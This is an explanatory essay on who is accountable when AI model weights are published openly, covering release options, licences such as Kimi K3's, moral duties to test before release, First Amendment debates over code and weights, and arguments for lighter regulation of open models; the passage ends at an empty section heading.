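# Accountability for openly released AI models, and whether free release justifies lighter oversight

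## What is an openly released AI model, and who answers for it?

A trained AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model text, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model and change it. A developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it. Many of the best-known developers keep the file on machines they control and sell access over the internet. Others release what is called an open-weight model by putting the file online for anyone to download, and they cannot recall the copies afterwards.

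People disagree about what such a developer owes to everyone else. Some think giving a model away is a public service that should earn lighter rules. Others answer that an irreversible release calls for more care, whatever the model's price. They disagree partly because people use "open", "free" and "accountable" to mean several different things.

Kimi K3 is a good running example. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, opened it to users of its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters. According to the programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the download is 1.56 terabytes. That is far too big for a home computer, but a company with a rack of suitable chips can run the model without dealing with Moonshot.

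### Open weights, fine-tuning and open source

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its discharge letters so that it writes them in the hospital's style. Someone else might fine-tune the same model on answers to requests it would otherwise refuse. Each resulting model is a derivative, which its maker can also publish.

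Closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, also allow some fine-tuning. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright along the generative-AI supply chain, mentions that OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its service in August 2023. Customers submit examples and OpenAI keeps the fine-tuned weights, so it can refuse the job or disable the resulting model. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model themselves, without an intermediary that could do either.

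A fully open release includes the training data and code as well as the weights, so outsiders can study what went into the model or repeat the training. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives as examples OLMo, a family of models that Lambert helped build; Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI; and SmolLM, from the company Hugging Face. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall between weights-only and fully open releases, since NVIDIA publishes much but not all of their training data.

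"Open source" is a narrower term than everyday use suggests. The Open Source Initiative, a body that has kept the standard definition for ordinary software since 1998, wrote one for AI in 2024. In *The Open Source AI Definition* it asks for four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. InfoQ (2024) lists what a developer has to supply for this: the parameters, the complete code for training and data processing, and detailed information about the training data. The data itself is not on the list. The Open Source Initiative reasons that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily start from its training data, so the data is not the equivalent of source code. Lambert's usage is stricter, as he counts a model as open source only if the data comes with it. (European Union law has its own test, with legal consequences.)

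Hardly any prominent release meets even the milder standard. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the data recipe the definition requires. The label is still used loosely. On 18 July 2026 the Beijing government called Kimi K3 open source in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), nine days before anyone could download it. Moonshot has been more careful. Its own materials consistently use "open weight", as Willison points out.

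### The range of release options

Developers have more than two choices for releasing a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (as on a website), available through a cloud platform or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) builds on this scale. It calls the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy" and adds that the benefits and risks depend on which components a developer publishes.

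The options differ most in what the developer can still do after release. With a hosted service, every request runs on machines the developer controls or rents, so the developer can refuse requests, log them, ban accounts or limit access to people it has vetted. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, quotes Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, who says that some providers give special access to researchers working on cyber defence, while academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

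"Download under restrictions" can mean that the developer approves each applicant before handing over the file, or that anyone can take the file under a licence that sets conditions on its use. Requiring approval can keep the weights away from someone, at least until an approved person leaks them. A licence only gives the developer grounds to complain or sue, and Lambert notes that many of these conditions remain untested in court. An unrestricted download requires no approval, and a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 lets people use, change, sell and pass on the model as long as they keep the notice.

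Developers often combine these options or move from one to the next. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 only as a hosted service for eleven days, during which it could have changed or withdrawn the model. It repeated this pattern with an improved version. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the new model was available immediately through the company's service and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights were released. A developer can widen access in steps like this, but it cannot restrict access again once the weights are released.

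### Who controls what between training and use

Several parties may handle a published model before it answers anyone's question.

| Party | What it does | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and decides how to release it | Training data, built-in safeguards, testing, release date, licence |
| Hosting site | Stores the files and offers them for download | Which files it lists or removes, and any gate before the download |
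| Fine-tuner | Trains the model further, often publishing the result | The derivative's behaviour, and what its description tells others |
| Cloud provider | Runs the model and sells access | Customer accounts, terms of service, filters, logs |
| Product builder | Puts the model inside an application | Instructions, tools, and permissions to read files or run code |
| User | Makes the requests | The purpose, and everything else as well if the user runs a private copy |

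Nearly all of the developer's control comes before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking material in K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights. Only Moonshot could have made that choice for the original model. After release, a developer can issue a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

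Hugging Face, the largest hosting site, holds more than three million public models, including over 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At that scale, a host can remove a file after a complaint but can hardly examine each one closely beforehand.

Cloud providers add their own terms. When Moonshot published K3, seven providers were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. NVIDIA runs K3 as a trial service under NVIDIA's terms. It states that it neither owns nor developed the model, and lists the licence as "Modified MIT", a name Moonshot had dropped for K3. Databricks, which sells data and AI services to companies, forbids customers to use Kimi models to build competing ones and makes them responsible for complying with its terms. So two customers who use identical weights may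 have agreed to different rules, and someone who downloads the weights deals with neither NVIDIA nor Databricks.

Product builders probably matter more than the debate over weights suggests. Foerster told Hall that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that turns a chatbot into an agent that can act by itself. A model with access to a computer's files can do things that the same model in a chat window cannot. An organisation that runs its own copy also takes over jobs that a closed developer would have done, including patching, monitoring and incident response (ComplexDiscovery, *Open weights, open questions*).

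In practice the roles overlap. Amazon both develops an open-weight model and sells access to it as a cloud provider. It can also be hard to tell a developer from a fine-tuner. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to a Hugging Face report summarised by the financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Some were only converted to another file format or for another type of chip. Others were trained further, after which the original developer's safety tests may no longer describe the model people are using.

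### What "accountable" can mean

Suppose a stranger fine-tunes a published model to stop it refusing requests, a cloud company runs the modified version for paying customers, and one customer uses it to break into a hospital's network. "The developer should be accountable" could then mean any of three demands.

It could be a demand that, before release, the developer test the model for hacking ability, build in safeguards, and withhold the weights if the results are bad enough. These duties suit open release quite well, because until publication the developer has the only copy and can do everything a closed developer can.

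It could also be a demand that the developer report and justify what it did afterwards. The developer would have to publish its test results, explain why it judged the release acceptable, and answer a regulator's questions after the break-in. A developer can account for its own decision at any time, but it usually cannot report how people used the model. In this story the cloud company has the logs, and if the attacker had run a private copy, there might be no logs outside the attacker's own machine.

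Or it could be a demand for liability, meaning that the developer pays compensation or a penalty for the harm. The length of the chain matters most here, because a court would ask whether the developer was careless, whether it could have foreseen this use, and how much of the blame belongs to the fine-tuner, the cloud company and above all the attacker.

A law can impose one of these kinds of accountability without the others. A developer might have to test a model before release and still owe the hospital nothing, or might face no rules until someone sues. Proposals for "lighter oversight" of open models are therefore hard to judge until their supporters say which kind they want to reduce.

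### What "free" can mean

A model can be free of charge, freely licensed or non-commercial, and none of these implies the others. Lambert recalls the slogan of the free software movement of the 1980s, "free as in freedom, not price". Many models that cost nothing to download do not meet that standard.

Anyone can download Kimi K3 without paying, but its licence places conditions on some uses. If a business sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, has revenue above 20 million dollars over any twelve months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially in any way. Products with more than 100 million users, or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Moonshot also sells access to K3 through its own service, charging 3 dollars per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) and 15 dollars per million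 of output, according to Willison.

Alibaba is a business, but it publishes Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which makes them both free of charge and freely licensed. The word "non-commercial" fits a public consortium in Switzerland, described by Mozilla, that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The same word also describes a licence that bans others from using a model commercially. Such a licence does not meet the usual definition of open source, which rules out discrimination between fields of use.

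### Who publishes weights, and why

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Besides Moonshot and Alibaba, they include DeepSeek, which uses the MIT licence, and Z.ai (Zhipu), maker of the GLM family. Terms can change within a family. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence but wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3, and Lambert reports that this licence requires a security review for companies above 10 billion dollars. Custom terms remain the exception. More than 80 per cent of Chinese open models above 20 billion parameters carry fairly permissive licences, the news service 钛媒体 reports in *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese, though this covers only traffic through one marketplace.

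American firms have been coming back. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, and Google moved its Gemma 4 models to Apache 2.0. NVIDIA has Nemotron, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab has Inkling. Meta announced in August 2026 that it would publish the weights of a new model, as Sunil (2026) relates in *Meta to release new AI model's weights*. The newest large release is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) published on 1 December, again under a custom licence. At the start of December the best open models trailed the best public closed ones by about three months, on the measure that Raschka (2026) uses in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

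Training such models costs a great deal, but supporters have several reasons for giving them away. Those Lambert lists include scientific progress, fear of concentrated power, and a belief in freedom, as well as the business strategy of making a complement cheap. A complement is something customers use together with the product a firm makes its money from. If good models are free, people spend more on the chips and cloud services that run them.

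That strategy fits several of the American releases. Hugging Face argues, in the report covered by 华尔街见闻, that NVIDIA and its rival AMD largely tune the models they publish to their own chips and use them to showcase the hardware. Amazon says it released Ergo because customers want control over their AI. It also sells Ergo through its cloud platform, Bedrock, and Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, describes a much faster mode that runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips. Amazon may have wanted both to meet that demand and to promote its cloud and chips, but the products a company sells are only indirect evidence of why it gives a model away.

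Moonshot's interest is easier to see because it is written into the licence. The newsletter Interconnected calls the 20-million-dollar threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The companies best placed to sell Kimi K3 to the public therefore have to reach an agreement with Moonshot first.

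## Why might publishing a model for free carry duties?

A developer's reasons for giving a model away, commercial or public-spirited, do not settle what it owes to people whom someone else may harm with the model. Take again the hospital whose network an attacker breaks into with a modified copy of a published model. The hospital never downloaded the model, agreed to its licence or dealt with the developer in any way. The case that the developer still owed it something runs like this:

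1. Publishing the weights is a deliberate act, and the developer could have done otherwise.
2. The developer can foresee some of the harms that people will do with the model.
3. The developer cannot undo the publication.
4. Before publication, nobody is better placed than the developer to find out what the model can do and to make it less dangerous.
5. Charging nothing changes none of this.

These premises lead to a duty if we add an assumption that most people accept in ordinary life: anyone who chooses to expose others to a serious risk should first take reasonable precautions. If that is right, the developer should decide carefully whether and how to publish, test the model for reasonably foreseeable dangers, and disclose what it found. Disclosure matters because others will use and build on the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that people usually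 expect closed models to meet something like product-safety standards, but that expectations of open models are less clear. It recommends that developers of open models state which safety practices they have carried out and which they are leaving to the companies that build on the model.

A developer's duties to strangers depend on how dangerous the model might be. A company that has trained a model nearly as capable as the best closed ones has substantial duties, while a student who publishes a small model for sorting email has almost none.

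None of this makes the developer answerable for every misuse. A duty of care governs how a developer decides, and a careful decision can still turn out badly, just as a doctor can examine a patient properly and miss a rare disease. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues similarly that developers of civilian AI bear some responsibility for military uses they could have foreseen, even if they never wanted them, but that taking steps to make those uses less likely may absolve them.

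### Other people's choices

The attacker in the hospital case freely decided to commit a crime. On one old view of responsibility, that decision means the developer's act did not cause the harm. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the view its best-known form in *Causation in the Law* (1959), arguing that when we trace a harm back to its cause, we normally stop at a person who brought it about freely and on purpose. It is certainly true that the attacker, not the developer, broke into the hospital.

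The argument does not need that claim, however. Hart and Honoré themselves treated giving someone the opportunity to do harm as a separate ground of responsibility. Someone who leaves a loaded gun on a park bench has done wrong, even if the stranger who picks it up makes a perfectly free decision to shoot. The stranger is fully to blame for the shooting, and that does not make leaving the gun there any less careless. (Courts have their own rules about when a third party's crime lets a careless person off.)

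People who build language technology disagree about how far such duties apply to their own work. Solaiman cites research in which about half of those asked thought professionals should be responsible for misuse of the systems they release.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) explains the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of distributed moral responsibility, under which everyone whose actions helped to cause a bad outcome is by default fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. In the hospital case, that would include the developer, the fine-tuner, the cloud company and presumably the chipmaker, unless there was some good reason to excuse them. That seems too sweeping as a starting point, and the argument doesn't require it. The paper also discusses whether toolmakers could reasonably have foreseen the consequences and had enough power to prevent them.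 If not, blaming them afterwards holds them to a responsibility they had no way of meeting at the time.

Those two conditions help explain why we do not usually blame toolmakers for what people do with their tools. A kitchen-knife maker can foresee that someone will use a knife in a stabbing, but it can do almost nothing to prevent that short of closing down, and an attacker could easily get a knife elsewhere. We expect more of companies that sell explosives, including some checks on buyers. A capable model might resemble either product. A knife-maker already knows what a knife can do, but a developer learns what its model can do largely by testing it. The developer therefore cannot use the knife-maker's excuse before it has tested the model.

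*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that unexpected uses turn up after release despite diligent checks before it, and that tests tend to cover a narrow range of uses and rely on benchmarks with known flaws. But a developer can have a duty to guard against a kind of crime without foreseeing the particular one. Anyone who trains a model that is good at finding flaws in software can predict that some people will use it to break into networks, even if nobody can predict which hospital will be attacked.

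Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the task of predicting harm between developers and deployers. Developers can anticipate general dangers, such as malware or help with designing chemical weapons. Deployers know the setting and can anticipate, for instance, that doctors in a particular hospital will rely too heavily on a diagnostic tool. A developer that chooses not to find out about dangers is not morally excused by its ignorance. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* compares this to throwing a rock at someone's head while refusing to think about where it will land.

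### If someone else would publish it anyway

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* says that publication has no "undo" function. This matters little if a rival is about to publish an equally good model, because holding back the first would deprive people of its benefits without protecting anyone for long.

This objection reduces what a developer owes to the extent that it is true. As a rough calculation, suppose there is a chance *p* that a model has a dangerous ability, and that three months of restricted access would reveal it in time to stop publication. Let *H* be the harm that publishing a dangerous model would add, and *B* the benefit of having the model three months sooner. Publishing at once is worthwhile only if *B* is greater than *p* × *H*. If the chance is one in fifty, the benefit of not waiting has to exceed one fiftieth of the added harm.

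If an equally dangerous model will be out in a month anyway, *H* shrinks to roughly the harm that people could do in one extra month. That may remove the case for waiting, though waiting may still be justified if software companies need the month to patch flaws that the model can find. *H* is smaller for a hosted service because the developer can withdraw the model when trouble appears. Researchers disagree about how large *H* is for real models, which is an empirical question.

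A developer that says "it would happen anyway" is making a factual claim about its own model and everyone else's, and it needs tests to support that claim. The claim also looks circular when several developers make it at once. If two laboratories each publish because they expect the other to, their predictions come true only because both act on them.

The developer is well placed to test a model because it can do so before publication and can give some outside researchers early access. Thousands more can examine a published model, and some will find problems that its makers missed, which supporters of openness rightly count as a benefit. But researchers who get access through publication get it at the same time as everybody else. The developer also has the expertise and computing power for broad testing, which Teichmann says most companies further down the chain lack. A small company that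 adapts a model for one narrow purpose should therefore not have to repair the original. It could reasonably test the model for that purpose, document the limits, and leave the heavier work to whoever trained the base model.

### Gifts and volunteers

A developer who gives a model away may still have duties, even to a hospital that never received the model. People who accept a gift do have much less to complain about than buyers, who have a contract with the seller and have paid for something that works.

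The duty to the hospital does not depend on a sale, because we owe it even to strangers not to endanger them carelessly. For example, someone who gives away a dog that bites should warn the new owner, partly to protect the neighbours, who neither paid for the dog nor received it.

Releasing a model for free can affect how much we may ask of its developer. Teichmann lists benefit as one of four grounds for assigning duties, alongside control, foreseeability and capability, on the principle that whoever profits from an activity should help bear its risks. By that measure, a university that earns nothing from a model owes less than a company that publishes one to sell more chips or cloud services. Price doesn't directly affect the other three grounds. A developer that charges nothing has as much control over the release decision as one that charges, and can foresee just as much.

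A more practical worry is that duties would scare volunteers away. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, notes that open-source software now supports most of the internet, and that the US military and the largest technology companies also depend on it. Plenty of people wrote such software in their spare time. Many would surely have stopped if they had been held responsible for whatever strangers did with it. For much the same reason, many places protect passers-by who give first aid from lawsuits over honest mistakes.

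This is a strong reason not to make developers pay for every misuse, but a weaker reason to excuse them from testing, because the amount of testing can rise with the model's capability. An organisation that can afford to train a model with trillions of weights can afford to examine it. The worry is most serious for universities, charities and small companies that fine-tune powerful models made by others. They may not know what a court or regulator would expect of them, and that uncertainty alone could lead them to give up. Any such duty would need a clear statement of who is exempt.

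### Buytaert's case that responsibility follows control

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) makes one of the better arguments against focusing only on the release decision. Buytaert, who founded the free website-building software Drupal and firmly supports open weights, complains that people often treat publication as the only choice that counts. He wants each party that handles a model to answer for what it controls. Developers would answer for testing and the release decision, hosting sites for showing where a file came from and keeping it intact, product builders for the permissions they grant, and users for deliberate misuse.

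Drupal is his model for this. If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, the site's owner is responsible, and the Drupal project is not responsible merely because its code was involved. But the project is accountable for its own decisions. When someone privately reports a security flaw, its security team keeps the report confidential while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix with a warning and tells site owners to upgrade.

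The comparison with Drupal is fair when applied to the fraudster, but not when applied to fixes. A flaw in Drupal endangers the people who run Drupal sites, so they want the new version, but someone who has stripped the safeguards from a model does not want them back. A model developer, unlike the Drupal team, therefore cannot do much of its duty after publication.

Buytaert would let a government block publication only as a rare last resort, when safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. The government would need clear evidence that releasing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools. It would also need clear evidence that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger, instead of just moving access to another country or channel. By catastrophic he means mass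 casualties or something comparably systemic, which excludes fraud, ordinary abuse and probably a break-in at one hospital. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed this line, though he thought one eventually would.

Buytaert's position mostly supports the argument from choice. He says the developer should answer for testing and for the decision to release, which it controls. He accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting a release, and that publishing a sufficiently dangerous model could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. His principle does rule out blaming the developer for permissions that a product builder granted, but the argument from choice doesn't depend on blaming the developer for those.

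Publishing a model ends its developer's control over it. Teichmann describes this as a reason for some of the lighter duties for open models in European law, because holding the original developer to certain obligations is impractical once a model is "in the wild". That is sensible for duties that need continuing control, such as watching how people use the model. But the developer is still responsible for its decision to give up control, just as a driver who releases the handbrake on a hill and steps out is to blame when the car rolls into the street.

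Buytaert's test also depends on the developer, or someone it gives access to, having examined the model and reported the results. Otherwise a government can't have clear evidence about an unpublished model. If developers had no duty to test and disclose, officials would rarely have the evidence to block even a very dangerous model.

The test is for governments. Officials might be right not to block a model, since a ban would only send people to a foreign equivalent, but the developer could still have been wrong to publish it without checking it first.

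### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

Publishing a book is also a deliberate act with foreseeable effects, and authors do not normally need permission to do it. If publishing weights is like publishing a book, then duties before release look like censorship. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* makes this case against limits on how researchers and developers distribute models, citing the First Amendment of the US Constitution and, in Europe, the freedom to share research results.

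A right to publish restrains governments, but it does not make every act of publishing responsible. A newspaper may print an accusation without asking permission, yet it still ought to check the accusation first. So free speech could rule out certain laws without refuting the moral argument that publishers have duties. In the United States, the debate over which laws free speech rules out goes back to two cases about encryption.

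Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he devised an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he needed an export licence to publish his paper, program or written instructions. The Ninth Circuit appeals court sided with him in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). It reasoned that programmers write source code, the human-readable text of a program, partly for other people to read, so the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a device for stopping speech before it happens. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no deadline once a case went to the President, and allowed no appeal to a court. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though lawyers and judges still cite it.

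The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They sent the case back for review under "intermediate scrutiny" rather than concluding that the professor who had sued could publish whatever he liked. Under that test, a restriction can stand if it serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and limits speech no more than necessary.

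Weights are harder to classify, because no one writes them and no one can read them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares a toy model's source code with its weights. Anyone who knows a little programming can follow the code, but even an expert sees only a list of numbers in the weights. He concludes that weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, agree, and they classify sharing weights as conduct.

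Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that a language model's weights are data, and that the instructions are in the separate software that runs them. He says the data encodes a huge body of human speech that people selected with care, much as an editor compiles an anthology. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different results from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. He adds that it doesn't matter that nobody can read the weights directly, because nobody can read the raw file of a digital photograph either.

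Paradis is right that a file's unreadability cannot be decisive. But a decoded photograph shows more or less what the photographer chose to show, while a model answers questions its developer never thought of. Paradis grants that models generally do not convey discrete ideas as a sentence does. Rozenshtein also overstates his side when he writes at one point that weights function "solely" as instructions, since researchers study them to learn how models work. The aim of a law probably matters more than the nature of the file. For example, a law against publishing models that excel at breaking into networks targets what a model does, while a law against models trained on disfavored newspapers targets a point of view.

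The Third Circuit's ruling in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) leans towards Rozenshtein's view. New Jersey had made it a crime to give digital files for printing a gun to people without a manufacturer's licence, and a company that publishes such files sued. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Anyone claiming protection has to show that the code, as actually used, communicates ideas. The court said judges should consider the type of code, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it conveys. It borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that nobody has a right to rob a bank even as a way to teach bank robbery.

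By that standard, a developer that released weights for scientists to study might have a better claim than one that released them only for people to run, even though the file would be the same. The law is not settled. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative" code without further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the Court has not yet said whether it will take the case (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, Supreme Court docket, 2026).

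If Paradis is right, a law restricting the publication of language models would need a compelling purpose and narrow drafting, and one based only on a model's size might well fail. He adds that courts have sometimes upheld restrictions under this strict standard when national security was at stake, and that his view is compatible with laws against AI systems that generate instructions for making illegal drugs. If Rozenshtein is right, the First Amendment would protect a release only in unusual cases, such as when someone publishes weights to protest regulation. Even then, the government could win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message.

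Open-ended licensing like the kind Bernstein fought would be the easiest to challenge. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, has advised the US government that it may need to tailor its policy on open models to these limits. A requirement to test for specified dangers, with a deadline for officials and a right of appeal, would at least avoid the faults that defeated the encryption rules.

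### How biologists publish dangerous findings

Biologists have faced a similar problem for longer. They call research "dual-use" if it has a good purpose but others could use the results to do harm. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to publish papers in *Science* and *Nature* on changes that let bird flu viruses spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In March 2012 it reviewed revised versions and recommended publishing both, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Both papers came out that year.

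The gift and free-speech objections should be strongest for research papers, because scientists give their findings away and a paper is clearly speech. Yet many biologists accept that someone other than the author should look at dangerous results before they are published. In 2003 a group of journal editors declared that they would sometimes ask for changes to a paper, or refuse it, if the potential harm of publishing outweighed the benefit. Nobody took this to mean that researchers would answer for every later misuse of an approved paper. Support for such review is not universal, and many virologists thought the panel's first recommendation was a mistake.

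The comparison is imperfect. A reader of the flu papers still needed a laboratory, materials and considerable skill to make the virus, whereas anyone with the right hardware can run a published model straight away. But an engineered flu virus could start a pandemic, and most models can't do anything comparable. Governments also fund much of biologists' research and can attach conditions to the money, which gives biologists a practical reason to accept review that a company training models with its own money doesn't have.

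The panel first planned to give the full methods only to people who needed them, such as health officials watching for dangerous strains. The plan failed partly because no one could set up a workable system in time. AI developers already have such a system in the hosted service, which they can open to vetted researchers for as long as testing takes.

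## Does openness justify lighter rules?

Even if a developer has a moral duty to test a powerful model before publishing it, lawmakers still have to decide what to require and of whom. So far, governments have often asked less of developers who release open models. The EU's AI Act exempts many open models from some documentation duties. In August 2026 the White House left them out of its voluntary testing framework, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

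People give at least five reasons for this lighter treatment, and they often mix them together. The reasons are easier to judge separately, because each would excuse different developers from different rules.

### Five reasons for an exemption

Some rules exist to make developers disclose information. If a developer has already published that information, filing it again is redundant, and lawmakers could drop the requirement. But this reasoning excuses a developer only from supplying what it has published, and a closed developer that published the same documents would deserve the same relief.

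Other rules depend on the developer still controlling the model. Since a developer can't monitor or recall downloaded copies, a law that required either would amount to a ban on publishing the model. Lawmakers who don't want a ban have to drop or rewrite those duties. This reasoning doesn't apply to testing before release, when the developer still controls the model.

The argument from public benefit is economic. When Alibaba gives away a Qwen model, a school that uses it may benefit greatly without paying. Alibaba then earns less than the model is worth, so companies may publish fewer models than would be best for everyone. Economists usually answer this problem with a subsidy, but an exemption from testing is a strange form of subsidy. Taxpayers fund a grant and can see how much it costs, whereas the harm from a skipped test falls on whoever is exposed to a danger the test would have caught,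 such as a hospital whose network an attacker breaks into. The exemption is also worth most to the developers whose tests are most expensive, and their models may not do the most good.

The cost to small and volunteer developers is another argument for lighter rules. Suppose a full set of safety tests costs 2 million dollars. A company with 10 billion dollars in annual revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of it on the tests, while a university group might spend its whole budget. That is a good reason to exempt the group or pay for its tests. It is an equally good reason to help a small start-up that keeps its weights closed, but it does not justify excusing Meta or Alibaba.

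The most ambitious argument for lighter rules is that open release keeps a few companies from holding too much power. If three or four companies control the best models, they can raise prices, cut customers off and decide what everyone's AI refuses to do. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, argues that the most advanced AI is too powerful to centralise (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). This argument supports keeping publication legal and making the rules affordable for challengers to follow. It would justify an exemption from testing only if testing stopped challengers from publishing, which is hard to believe of a rich developer unless approval takes so long that the model is out of date by the time it is approved.

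Even together, the reasons for lighter rules don't help a rich developer much. The developer could fairly claim less paperwork, an exemption from monitoring copies of its model, perhaps a subsidy, and the right to publish. It would still have no excuse for failing to test a highly capable model before releasing it.

### How much do published weights reveal?

Outsiders can learn a lot from published weights, which anyone can download, so the claim that openness already supplies the information is plausible. Researchers can run the model as often as they like without permission, study its internal calculations, modify it, and repeat an experiment a year later on exactly the same model. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, says losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for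 doing research".

However, a model's weights contain no readable record of its training. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) notes that researchers often lack the training data, details of how developers selected it, and the procedures they used to shape the model's behaviour with human feedback. The paper concludes that without these, outsiders can't verify safety claims and can only observe outputs.

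Open weights let outsiders check claims about what a model can do more fully than claims about how it was trained. If a developer claims that its model can't help with a certain kind of attack, anyone with the weights can test the model, including after fine-tuning it to stop refusing. Moonshot says it cut hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Outsiders can measure whether the model is worse at hacking than its predecessor, but they can't inspect what Moonshot removed.

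Most large developers publish little beyond the weights. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025) found that the makers of DeepSeek-R1, LLaMA and Mistral's models held back their training data, how they prepared it, and their full training methods. *OPEN-1B* (2026) lists Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM as examples of models with published weights but only partial transparency about data. Nobody can exactly repeat the training run of even a fully open model such as OLMo, because training is not fully deterministic. The OPEN-1B project aims to solve this by publishing a record of the whole computation that others can verify.

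*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) calls a model "fully transparent" only if the developer publishes all or most of the data it used from every stage of training. The paper adds that publishing data and methods makes it easier for a country to train its own model, because it can build on what others have released.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that people need the weights to repurpose a model, but the training code and data to reproduce it. A developer that publishes only weights therefore releases the part that most expands what other people can do, while withholding the parts that would best explain the model. If the developer is also exempt from documentation requirements, the public takes on the risk of openness without getting much of the information that was supposed to justify the exemption.

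Some of the most useful safety information isn't in the weights or other released files, such as which dangerous abilities the developer tested for, what it found, and why it decided to release the model. A regulator could run its own tests on the published model, but by then it would be too late to stop the release.

### Open-washing

Critics call it "open-washing" when a developer markets a system as open but withholds key parts that outsiders would need to examine or reuse it. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), the audience for this marketing includes policymakers and regulators as well as customers. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) had already objected that developers were falsely promoting models as "open-source" when they had released only the weights, and proposed ranking models by how completely their developers publish the components.

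If the law exempts open models from some rules, developers can save money by calling their models open. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how open a model must be to qualify, and their approaches differ widely. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, contrast two examples. Singapore's framework for generative AI expects open-source developers to provide all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain the model. An American transparency bill from 2023 mentions a possible exemption from data disclosure for open-source models, but doesn't define open source. Under a loose reading of that bill, a company could withhold its training data because its model was open, even though many people would say that a model isn't open source if its training data is withheld.

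### An economic model of the exemption

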